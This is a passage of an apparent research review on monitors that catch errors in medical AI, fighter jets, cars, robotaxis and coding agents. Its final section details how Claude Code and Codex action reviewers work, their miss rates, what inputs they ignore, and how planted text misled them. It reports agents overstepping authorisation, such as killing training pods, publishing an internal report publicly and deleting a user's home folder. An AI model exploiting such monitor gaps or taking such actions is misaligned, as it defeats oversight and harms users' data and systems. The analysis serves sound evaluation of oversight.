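PRAIM, which Eisemann and colleagues published in 2025, followed 463,094 women at 12 German screening sites. The AI marked the scans it classified as normal with high confidence, about 57 percent of the total, and left the others unmarked. If a radiologist judged a scan normal but the AI had rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert showed the suspicious area, and the radiologist could change the assessment or keep it.

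With the AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. They recalled slightly fewer women for further tests, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3. The safety net raised an alert on 3,959 scans, or 1.5 percent of the scans read with AI. Radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 of these cases, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, so about 5 percent of alerts led to a diagnosis. Because a second radiologist also read each scan, some of those 204 cancers might have been found anyway.

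The AI was usually right when it marked a scan as normal, but not always. Of the scans it marked as normal, radiologists sent about 8,000 for further discussion. They recalled 1,905 of these women, 20 of whom had cancer. If radiologists had skipped those scans, they would have avoided about 95 recalls for every cancer missed.

PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI software, and they may have used it more often on scans that looked easy. The researchers adjusted for the AI's assessment of each scan and for who read it, but some bias could remain.

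The Swedish MASAI trial randomised about 106,000 women. In the AI group, one radiologist read most scans, and two read those with the highest risk scores. The radiologists could also see the AI's marks on suspicious areas. The control group had the usual two readers.

| | Two readers | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Scan readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
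| Women recalled | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| Cancers found between screenings | 93 | 82 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |

In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published the trial's figures on interval cancers, which are cancers found between screenings. These matter because screening either missed them or came too early to detect them, and they tend to be more dangerous. The trial showed, as intended, that AI-supported reading did not lead to many more of them. The rate was 12 percent lower in the AI group, but the confidence interval runs from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher.

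Screening with AI found 76 more cancers but led to only 11 fewer interval cancers, which are those diagnosed between screenings. Most of the additional cancers would therefore have appeared at the next screening, later, or never. Finding a slow-growing cancer that would never have caused symptoms exposes a woman to treatment for no benefit, so the results of later screening rounds will matter. The trial also can't separate the effect of sorting the scans from the effect of showing radiologists marks on them.

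Even so, MASAI provides the strongest evidence that confidence-based deferral can work in routine care. It reduced readings by 44 percent without losing accuracy. A radiologist still read every scan, so a mistake by the AI usually meant that one radiologist read the scan instead of two. In the simulated deferral studies, by contrast, the AI decided many cases alone.

### Monitors that check a medical AI

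There is less evidence on monitors that look for errors in a medical AI. Fang and colleagues provide one of the few examples with detailed figures. They used five extra models to check a commercial program that detects brain bleeds. If a hospital flagged every scan on which at least one of the five disagreed with the program, then by the study's counts it would flag about 44 percent of scans and catch roughly 77 percent of the program's errors. The program would be wrong on 35 percent of the flagged scans, and 36 percent of the scans it read correctly would also be flagged.

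In a hospital where the program was wrong on one scan in twenty instead of one in five, the same rates would give a precision of about 10 percent, and radiologists would have to recheck more than a third of all scans. The hospital could flag fewer scans by requiring more of the five models to disagree, but it would catch fewer errors.

The second version of the Epic model uses a simpler check. Epic advises hospitals to disregard its scores during a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, because they are unreliable. This is a form of abstention. Wong and colleagues found that between 10 and 30 percent of sepsis patients at the four health systems met the definition before the model could give a usable score, and they left these patients out of the accuracy figures. Counting them as missed lowers the detection rate from 60 percent to between 42 and 54 percent. Because these patients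 had only just arrived, doctors may already have been examining many of them.

COMPOSER's abstentions affected far fewer patients with sepsis, because it could score most of them at other times. But staff also need to know what to do when a model abstains. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to treat an indeterminate case differently from a low-risk one. They suggest distinguishing between the reasons for abstaining, so that staff could be advised to order more tests when data are missing.

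### Precision, timing and who receives the alert

Most research on sepsis alarms measures only their accuracy. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) found that just 3 of 11 studies of machine-learning alarms measured the alarms' effects in practice. Kshatri (2026), in *From AUC to Action*, argues that hospitals should judge an alarm by whether it safely changes care, including whether it leads to overtreatment.

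Precision is a poor guide to benefit unless we also know how much work each alert creates. PRAIM's safety net was wrong about 19 times in 20, yet it led to many cancer diagnoses. Each alert took little work to check because the radiologist already had the scan open and the alert marked the place to look. A sepsis alert with higher precision can be more of a burden, because someone may have to go to the patient, take measurements and order tests, and the alert may fire again a few hours later.

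An alert also has to arrive early enough to affect a decision. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026), the Epic model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87 percent of cases, but in only 53 percent when researchers used data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. In San Diego's emergency department, COMPOSER's alarms came a median of 2.1 hours before doctors ordered antibiotics, compared with 0.6 hours for Epic's.

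Earlier alerts are not always better. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that the developers of TREWS made it wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting, because clinicians asked them to. Clinicians get less warning this way, but they have something they can check. They recorded an assessment of 89 percent of the system's 31,591 alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38 percent of those they assessed. Similar rule-based alarms at other hospitals had a precision below 20 percent.

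Whether anyone acts on an alert can depend on who receives it. In San Diego, COMPOSER's alerts went to nurses, who open patients' records more often than emergency doctors do. Each nurse received fewer than two alerts a month on average, and nurses dismissed only 6 percent without giving a response. For more than half of the alerts, they replied that they would notify a doctor immediately. At one large health system, by contrast, staff acknowledged only 13 percent of the Epic model's alerts in 2023.

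*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* attributes much of TREWS's success to the nurses and doctors who helped design it, but acknowledges that the two systems differ in many other ways. The trial with the pharmacist is more informative because it used the Epic model. Patients received antibiotics sooner, even though this model was no more sophisticated than the one whose alerts other hospitals ignored. A pharmacist can check and prepare the drug, which removes a step between the warning and the treatment. But the trial had no group in which the alert went to doctors alone, so it can't show how much of the improvement was due to the pharmacist.

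## Crash statistics and accident investigations in flying and driving

A pilot diving towards a hillside or a driver closing in on a stopped truck has a few seconds at most to react, so engineers have built monitors that take control of the aircraft or car themselves. Most of these monitor a human pilot or driver, so they provide little evidence about detecting an AI system's mistakes. But they do show what happens when a monitor can override whoever is in control, over many years and billions of miles. Accidents involving driverless cars add a few cases in which the driver was software.

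### Fighter aircraft that pull up by themselves

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is installed on US F-16 and F-35 fighters. It prevents crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, for example after losing consciousness or becoming disoriented. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory's summary, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, such crashes cause 75 percent of F-16 deaths, and the system can prevent 98 percent of them.

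The FAA VAIL Project's introduction to the design divides it into a monitor and an avoidance controller. The monitor uses GPS and a stored terrain map to continually calculate where the aircraft would go if the escape manoeuvre began immediately. Only when that path is about to enter a safety margin above the ground does the controller roll the aircraft upright and pull up at about five times the force of gravity. Laboratory robots with safety overrides switch controllers by the same rule. Defence Blog notes that the pilot can override the aircraft's manoeuvre.

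The designers of the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) required it first to do no harm, then not to impede the pilot, and only then to avoid the ground. Fighter pilots dive and fly low on purpose, so a system that intervened whenever the ground was near would constantly get in their way. *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)* (Suplisson, 2015) describes the solution as an aggressive and timely manoeuvre.

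Because it acts automatically, the system can also wait longer than a warning could. A jet flying at 200 metres per second in a 30-degree dive loses 100 metres of height every second. Rolling upright for one second uses 100 metres, and pulling out at five times gravity uses about 135 more, so the system can wait until the jet is about 235 metres above the ground, plus the safety margin. If the pilot needed two seconds to react, a warning would have to sound at about 435 metres. A pilot who deliberately held the dive to 300 metres would set off the warning but not the automatic pull-up.

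Earlier systems gave many nuisance warnings. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998), in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*, identified excessive nuisance warnings as the technology's main limitation, because pilots quickly learned to ignore them. Test pilots' trust in Auto GCAS later depended partly on whether it avoided nuisance activations. Altunkaya and Ozkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design*, argue that researchers still pay too little attention to preventing them.

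An aircraft that cannot pull up as sharply has to start pulling up earlier, which makes nuisance activations harder to avoid. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (2025) evaluates a NASA version tuned for a general aviation airplane and measures protection and nuisance activations separately. A single score could hide the fact that a system prevents every crash by intervening far too often.

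AFRL credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, though the count is undated and may have risen. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes one case in which the system rolled an F-16 upright during a training flight after the pilot lost consciousness and could not have responded to a warning.

Each save is strong evidence that the monitor prevented a crash, because the aircraft had so little time left, though a few of the pilots might still have recovered at the last moment. The count leaves out needless pull-ups, so it cannot be used to calculate the system's precision. A needless pull-up usually takes a few seconds from a mission, which is very little compared with losing a life and an aircraft. By the break-even formula in the theory section, the system could make a great many of them and still be worth using, provided that pilots did not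 start overriding it out of annoyance.

### Emergency braking and rear-end crashes

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) uses a camera, radar or both to detect when the car is about to hit something ahead, and brakes if the driver does not react in time. The largest studies of its effect come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers share data with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

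PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports from 16 states. The table shows the estimated reduction in the type of crash that each system is meant to prevent. "Unclear" means the estimate was not statistically significant.

| System | Type of crash | All crashes | Moderate or worse injury | Serious or fatal injury |
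|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEB | Hitting the vehicle ahead | 49.1% | 55.3% | 41.8% |
| Pedestrian AEB | Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | 8.5% (injury crashes only) | 7.9% | 10.0% |
| Lane departure warning | Leaving the road | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Warning and steering correction | Leaving the road | 5.3% | 9.2% | Unclear |
| Warning, correction and lane centring | Leaving the road | 4.4% | 10.6% | 12% |

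The lane systems allow a rough comparison between warning drivers and steering for them. Only the systems that also steer produced a clear reduction in crashes, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference from warnings alone could be due to chance. Drivers also use lane-keeping systems less than other assistance features, and the PARTS data show only whether a car had a system, not whether it was on.

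A simple count of crashes would mislead if cars with AEB spent more or less time in traffic than cars without it. PARTS therefore estimates each group's exposure to traffic from the number of times its cars were hit from behind, a number AEB should have little effect on. Suppose cars without AEB hit the vehicle ahead 1,000 times and were hit from behind 1,000 times, while cars with AEB hit the vehicle ahead 600 times and were hit from behind 1,200 times. The ratio of the first count to the second is 1 without AEB and 0.5 with it, a reduction of 50 percent. The actual analysis also adjusts for factors such as driver age, weather and model year.

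Using actual mileage barely changes the estimate. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) used odometer readings for a smaller set of vehicle models and estimated a 50 percent reduction, compared with 48 percent using the usual method.

If cautious people were more likely to choose a car with AEB, both methods would credit the system with some of their caution, because cautious drivers hit fewer cars but may be hit from behind almost as often as anyone else. Any such bias should have mattered less as AEB became standard equipment, yet the estimated reduction rose from 45.5 percent for model years 2015 to 2017 to 51.6 percent for 2021 to 2023. The scarcity of new cars without AEB complicates the later comparison, and the researchers had to adjust for it.

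AEB helps less with older drivers and in bad weather or poor road conditions. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) found that cars with AEB make up an unusually large share of the cars that hit the vehicle ahead when the driver is older, on curves and on wintry roads. These associations do not measure how well the brakes worked, but each points to conditions in which a sensor may detect the obstacle late or the tyres may grip badly.

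### Braking for no reason

Crashes are so rare per mile that most activations of automatic emergency braking (AEB) could be false even if the system seldom made a mistake. In the mileage study, cars without AEB hit the vehicle ahead about once every 4.5 million miles. A system that prevented every such crash but braked unnecessarily once every 100,000 miles would produce 45 false activations for each crash it prevented, a precision of about 2 percent.

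Drivers do report such braking, and some have been hit from behind as a result:

- **Nissan.** In 2019, Claims Journal (2019) reported an NHTSA investigation of the Rogue, with more than 840 complaints, 14 crashes and five injuries.
- **Daimler trucks.** NHTSA listed 347 incidents when it upgraded an investigation of model years 2017 to 2022, including 24 crashes or fires and eight injuries.
- **Hyundai.** NTD's *Hyundai Recalls 421,000 Cars in US Over Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) covers a recall over faulty camera software. Consumer Reports counts 376 reports, four rear-end crashes and four injuries.

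Crashes make up about 1 percent of the Hyundai reports and 7 percent of the Daimler ones. The true share of false activations that lead to a crash is probably lower, because many drivers never report a sudden stop that did no damage.

Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) describes an investigation that ended without a recall. NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists 1,182 complaints of sudden deceleration at higher speeds with the system under investigation switched on and no obstacle ahead. NHTSA closed the investigation after more than four years, citing a low demonstrated hazard to drivers, but added that the closure was not a finding that the cars had no defect.

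The mileage study also tested for this kind of harm. If false braking caused many collisions, cars with AEB would be hit from behind more often than other cars, but they were hit about 6 percent less often per mile. A more cautious calculation gives a range from 14 percent less often to 3 percent more often.

Even at the worst end of that range, AEB would prevent far more collisions than it caused. Cars with the system were hit from behind about 390 times per billion miles, so a 3 percent increase would mean about 11 extra collisions. Over the same distance, the system prevented about 90 collisions with the vehicle ahead. These figures are averages over many models, and a particular model with faulty software could still do more harm than good. PARTS also could not adjust the mileage figures for who was driving or where.

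In May 2024, NHTSA adopted a rule that sets minimum standards for automatic emergency braking (AEB) on all new cars and light trucks. The law firm Nelson Mullins cites the agency's estimate that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. NHTSA put the cost at roughly $350 million a year, or about $23 per vehicle. That is less than $1 million per life saved, even without counting the injuries prevented. The agency put the net benefit at roughly $6 billion to $7 billion.

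The standard requires systems to work at up to 90 miles per hour, which makes false alarms harder to avoid. A car braking at 8 metres per second squared needs about 25 metres to stop from 45 miles per hour and 100 metres from 90. At the higher speed, the system has to recognise an obstacle from four times as far away, where its sensors capture less detail, or it will brake too late to do more than reduce the force of the collision.

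In November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major carmakers to meet its automatic emergency braking mandate from 2029 to 2031. According to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, current systems struggle to avoid contact at high speed and in low light. The agency also asked for data on false braking and the risks of unexpected stops, so it evidently has not settled its view of those problems. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes a safety group that calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

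These results apply only partly to AI drivers. Radar helps a human driver who looks away because the two tend to fail at different times. If a driverless car's emergency brake used the same camera and software as its driving system, both could miss the same pedestrian.

### When every car asks for help at once

A monitor that works for individual cars can fail across a fleet, as happened in San Francisco in December 2025. Nearly a third of the city lost power, and requests from Waymo cars to remote staff piled up. Torres (2025) reported videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

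The cars had detected the dark lights correctly, but the staff could not answer their confirmation requests fast enough. The threshold for sending a request also contributed to the problem. Waymo explains that it had set up the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. While a car waited for an answer, it stood in the road and blocked others. A commentary at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so staff might have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car as a separate case.

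Suppose a company has 1,000 cars and ten people who answer their requests for help, and each answer takes about a minute. On a normal day, each car asks for help once every five hours, independently of the other cars. The team receives 200 requests an hour and can answer 600, so only about one request in 400 has to wait.

Then the power fails, and each car reaches a doubtful traffic light after every 20 minutes of driving. The team now receives about 50 requests a minute and can answer ten. After ten minutes, roughly 300 cars are stopped. The queue stops growing when about 800 cars are waiting, because the 200 still moving produce only ten new requests a minute. By then, each car waits about 80 minutes for an answer.

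The company would need about 50 people to keep up, but only three or four would be busy on a normal day. A cheaper remedy is to answer the question once for all the cars. Waymo chose this approach and sent its fleet information about the power cut so that the cars could cross junctions with unlit traffic signals more decisively. During the power cut itself, it paused the service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

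An operator planning remote support therefore needs to know both the average number of requests and how many a single event could trigger. A false alarm rate from ordinary days does not measure the second, because requests on those days arrive at different times and have different causes.

### Braking that waited for confirmation

In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. An operator behind the wheel was supposed to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its investigation in 2019.

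The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber also had not designed the software to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact.

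Even then, the car did not brake hard. Uber had added a one-second delay before emergency manoeuvres because false alarms had made its test cars brake or swerve violently. The delay gave the software time to confirm the danger and the operator time to take over. After that second, the car would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent a collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gently. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

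The car was travelling at about 43 miles per hour, so braking hard at 1.2 seconds would have been too late to stop it. But at a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, hard braking would have roughly halved the speed at impact. The rule for what to do after the delay made the outcome worse, because it called for gentle braking when the car could make a collision less severe but not prevent it.

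Detection failed first, because the software recognised the danger too late. The delay then acted like a threshold set too high for a person in the road. The operator, who was the fallback, had been looking at a phone, and the NTSB named that distraction as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for doing too little about operators' tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works.

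The car, a Volvo, already had a separate monitor: its own emergency braking system, which Uber had disabled while its software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the accident with that system switched on. The car avoided the woman in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. These simulations come from the system's manufacturer, but they suggest that a simple, independent monitor could have caught a mistake made by the more elaborate software.

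Uber had some reason to worry about false alarms. In the 18 months before the accident, its self-driving test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The investigation did not establish how many of these followed an unnecessary stop. A test car that braked at every doubtful object would probably have been hit more often, though with far less harm than a death. After the accident, Uber removed the delay.

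### A pull-over manoeuvre that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but ran into her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

Cruise told NHTSA in its recall report that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Its cars were designed to leave the traffic lane after some collisions instead of stopping where they were. In a review commissioned by Cruise, the engineering firm Exponent found that the car had also failed to locate the pedestrian correctly after hitting her. Exponent added that an attentive human driver would have known something had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

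The initial braking worked, but too late to prevent the collision. The software then failed to detect what the car had hit and where the person was, so it chose the wrong fallback. It chose to pull over, when the only safe response with a person underneath the car was to stay still. Pulling over is usually sensible after a minor side impact, because a stopped car can cause a second crash.

Cruise updated the software on all 950 cars so that they would remain stationary after a similar collision. In the San Francisco power cut, however, standing still was the problem. A fallback that is safe in one situation can be harmful in another, so the monitor has to identify the situation well enough to choose the right fallback. If it cannot, a designer has to decide which mistake would be worse, in this case delaying traffic by blocking a lane or risking an injured person's life by moving over her.

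### From one accident to a failure rate

Investigators can reconstruct a failure in great detail. Uber's software recorded each classification and its time, so the NTSB could trace the late braking to the discarded movement history and the one-second delay. A statistical study could have shown that Uber's cars braked late, but it would probably not have explained why. A single accident also proves that a failure is possible, which may justify a redesign when the harm is severe.

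An accident report cannot show how often the same monitor helps, because nobody investigates journeys on which nothing went wrong. Uber's delay may have prevented many unnecessary stops, and Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre may have cleared many lanes safely. Without records of those journeys, nobody can calculate precision, recovery rate or disruption rate. Auto GCAS has the opposite gap, because its public record consists mostly of successes. The AEB studies can estimate a benefit because millions of similar cars were on the road with and without the system.

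Operators of driverless cars rarely have such a comparison, and severe failures are too rare for counts to give a reliable rate. Cruise estimated that a collision like the one in October 2023, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles under the old software. To show with 95 percent confidence that such a failure happens less than once in 10 million miles, a company would have to drive about 30 million miles without one. For a rate of once in 100 million miles, it would need about 300 million. A major software update partway through would weaken the evidence from the earlier miles.

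Reports also depend on what the company discloses. Cruise's first crash reports to NHTSA omitted that the car had dragged the pedestrian. In 2024, the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for the omission. A regulator reading only those first reports would have learned about the collision and the braking, but not about the fallback that made the injuries worse.

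## Operating records of monitors on deployed language models

Crash records miss most false alarms, because nobody files a report when a fighter jet pulls up needlessly or a car brakes for a shadow. Coding agents leave a fuller record, because the software can log every action that a monitor checks. The companies that run them can count approvals, blocks and retries. But they can't observe what a blocked command would have done, and they learn of a dangerous action that the monitor missed only if someone notices it.

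### How Claude Code decides what may run

Claude Code's auto mode, introduced in the first section, treats the agent's proposed actions in one of three ways:

- Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file or searching text, run immediately. So do actions that match a narrow rule the user has written, such as permission to run a code formatter.
- Edits to files inside the project also run immediately, because the user can review them later through version control.
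- Everything else goes to a classifier, a language model that decides whether the action may run. This includes shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes to files outside the project.

Auto mode suspends broad user rules, such as permission to run any Python script, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

The classifier starts with a fast filter, which outputs "block" or "allow" as a single token and is instructed to err towards blocking. If the filter allows an action, the action runs. If not, the classifier processes the same material again, this time reasoning step by step before it decides. Anthropic limits this second stage to flagged actions because reasoning takes more computation.

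The classifier's instructions contain more than 20 rules about what to block, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, turning off logging or sending internal data to outside services. The classifier must also judge whether the user authorised the action. In Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code. The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the local copies. Auto mode's policy is to block such deletions.

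The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. Neither a persuasive explanation from the agent nor text that an attacker planted in a web page can therefore influence its decision. The classifier also loses some useful information. For example, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job or guessed. In Anthropic's tests, adding the explanations and results made the classifier worse on dangerous actions. Showing it only the agent's actions reduced misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

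A separate probe scans tool results for planted instructions and warns the agent about them. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to continue, until it has been blocked three times in a row or twenty times in a session.

### What the reasoning stage gains and loses

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for the fast filter alone and for the complete classifier.

| Test set | Error | Fast filter alone | With reasoning stage |
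|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions beyond what the user authorised | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

If almost all of the 10,000 actions were harmless, the filter alone would block about 850 of them, and the reasoning stage would release about 810 of those. If 10 in 10,000 actions were dangerous, the reasoning stage would also release about one dangerous action that the filter had caught. Using the filter alone would be better only if stopping that one action mattered more than avoiding about 800 false blocks.

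If errors are independent, a false-block rate of 0.4 percent gives a chance of 1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰, or about one in three, of at least one false block in 100 checked actions. With the filter alone, a false block would be almost certain. Errors probably cluster, because a project that needs unusual commands may trigger the same mistake repeatedly. Fewer than a third of runs of 100 checked actions would then have a false block, but some would have several.

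The 17 percent miss rate is less certain because it comes from only 52 actions, of which the monitor missed about 9. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic collected these actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not authorised it to overwrite the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

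Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all checks, but arguably a step back for those who review every command carefully. Anthropic's later experiment with 1,053 testers suggests that few people review commands carefully.

### Which sessions the production data compare

Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, but Anthropic reports that they reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they don't accept everything automatically. Plans may be easier to judge than commands, or more often wrong.

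Many users have also reduced the number of approval prompts they receive. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. Comparisons with manual approval therefore include users who had partly switched it off.

Anthropic compared sessions with manual approval to sessions in auto mode, using data from May and June 2026. Its safety pipeline had already flagged all of these sessions for review, and they came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A language model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. At least one seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those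 in auto mode. Serious harm here means damage on the level of deleting rows from a live database.

These percentages would reflect the risk in ordinary use only if the pipeline flagged both kinds of session equally often. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the pipeline flagged 1,000 with manual approval and 2,600 in auto mode, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer and contain more to flag. About 63 sessions of each kind would then contain serious harm, and the two methods would be equally safe per session. If the pipeline flagged equal numbers instead, auto mode would have reduced the number of sessions with serious harm by more than half. Anthropic does not report how many sessions of each kind the pipeline flagged.

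Users also choose the mode according to the task. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about three customers, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who prefers auto mode but switches to checking each action by hand when the agent works on live infrastructure. If many users do this, manual sessions contain more of the riskiest work and would show more serious harm even if both methods caught the same share of dangerous actions.

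Selection also affects the figure of about 25 percent more pull requests in the first section, because those customers chose the mode themselves. Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default, but this measures how often it stops, not how much useful work it completes.

Auto mode became the default for individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, while enterprise customers still had to turn it on. Comparing how output changed in the two groups over the following weeks would be less affected by which customers wanted the mode.

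Gusto found a denial in about 10 percent of its session transcripts since mid-May. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow down legitimate tasks, but we can't tell from a count of denials how many were correct. At a false alarm rate of 0.4 percent, about 10 percent of sessions with around 26 checked actions would contain a mistaken denial even if the agent never attempted anything dangerous.

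A single block can prevent a large loss. During a long session at Anthropic, an agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. In another case, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. One such block could make up for many retries, but Anthropic selected these examples, and they do not show how often such blocks occur.

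### Reviewing only what leaves the sandbox

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit those in permitted folders and run local commands. It needs approval for anything outside these limits, such as connecting to the internet. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI replaced the user's approval with a second agent's.

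They illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI:

| Outcome | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, after which Codex found a safer alternative | 4 |
| Denied, after which Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 |

With manual approval, users would have received 720 requests instead of 3. If each request took 30 seconds, they would have spent six hours on them instead of a minute and a half. The ratio depends on how much the sandbox permits.

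The snapshot shows a large reduction in interruptions, but not how many of the seven denials were correct. The reviewer approved 99.1 percent of a sample of actions that users had approved. The other 0.9 percent are not all false alarms, because users also approve commands they haven't understood.

A denial rate of about 1 percent of reviewed actions is tolerable because the sandbox lets most actions run without review. If denials are independent, a run of 100 actions has about a 7 percent chance of at least one denial. If the reviewer checked every action and denied 1 percent, the chance would be 63 percent. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for the feature, advises users with too many reviews to adjust the sandbox first, for example by adding a scratch folder the agent can write to.

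The reviewer receives more information than Claude Code's classifier, including tool results and the agent's visible messages, and it can make read-only checks. This helps it judge what a command will do, but also exposes it to misleading text. If it denies three requests in a row, or 10 of the last 50, Codex ends the current turn. The user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer still checks the retry and may deny it again.

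On artificial test cases, the reviewer caught 90.3 percent of actions that went too far and 99.3 percent of three kinds of attack with planted instructions. The rate for attacks fell to 90.2 percent when the researchers also counted those that aimed to delete or alter data. They attribute most of the extra misses to cases that weren't serious enough to block. They also found cases in which text misled the reviewer into approving commands, and they caution that the reviewer never examines what happens inside the sandbox.

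Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. This happened most often when users had given the agent full access and turned off the sandbox and Auto-review. The agent tried to redefine the user's home folder as a temporary one, then deleted the real home folder by mistake. These reports fit the idea that the protections help, but estimating how much would require the number of sessions run in each mode.

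### An update that made a reviewer worse

Rewriting a reviewer's instructions can quickly change its error rate. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI released version 0.144.0 of Codex's command-line tool with new instructions for the Auto-review agent, named Guardian in the code. According to *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, an article on the incident, the reviewer then treated ordinary uploads of code to private repositories as data theft.

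Version 0.144.2 restored the earlier instructions four days later. In the release note quoted in the article, OpenAI described the change as "rolling back a prompting regression". This confirms that the update had made something worse, but the quoted text does not mention false blocks. The account of false blocks is second-hand, and the article does not say how many users or actions were affected.

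Such a change could have a large effect. If a false alarm rate rose from 0.4 to 4 percent, the chance of at least one false block in 100 checked actions would rise from 33 to 98 percent. An agent can normally recover from a false block by retrying, but not if the reviewer rejects every attempt of the same kind. For example, an agent that has to upload its code to finish a task has no safer alternative, and three refusals end its turn.

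Operators can check for this problem before releasing an update by running the new instructions on stored actions that the old reviewer approved. A few hundred routine uploads would reveal a rule that blocked most of them, but could miss a rare new error, which could still affect many users of a popular tool.

### Misuse classifiers and weaker models

Codex also has a monitor, a cyber-risk classifier, that checks conversations for signs that people are using Codex to attack computer systems. The classifier can reroute a request from GPT-5.6 Sol to the less capable GPT-5.2, or hide the response and warn the user that the account has been flagged.

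Sending a request to a weaker model is a form of deferral, so the harm from a false alarm depends on how well the weaker model does the task. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol would complete 80 percent of a user's tasks and GPT-5.2 would complete 60 percent. Rerouting 100 legitimate tasks would mean 20 fewer completed, while refusing them would mean 80 fewer. If GPT-5.2 could do the tasks equally well, rerouting would do little harm, but it would also do little to limit an attacker.

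*The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* found at least ten substantial complaints about false flags between April and July 2026, mostly from people who work on security or infrastructure. Defending a system involves much of the same vocabulary as attacking one, so a developer who asks for help checking credentials or testing access permissions may look like an intruder. According to the article, such terms may build up over a session until harmless requests also trigger the classifier.

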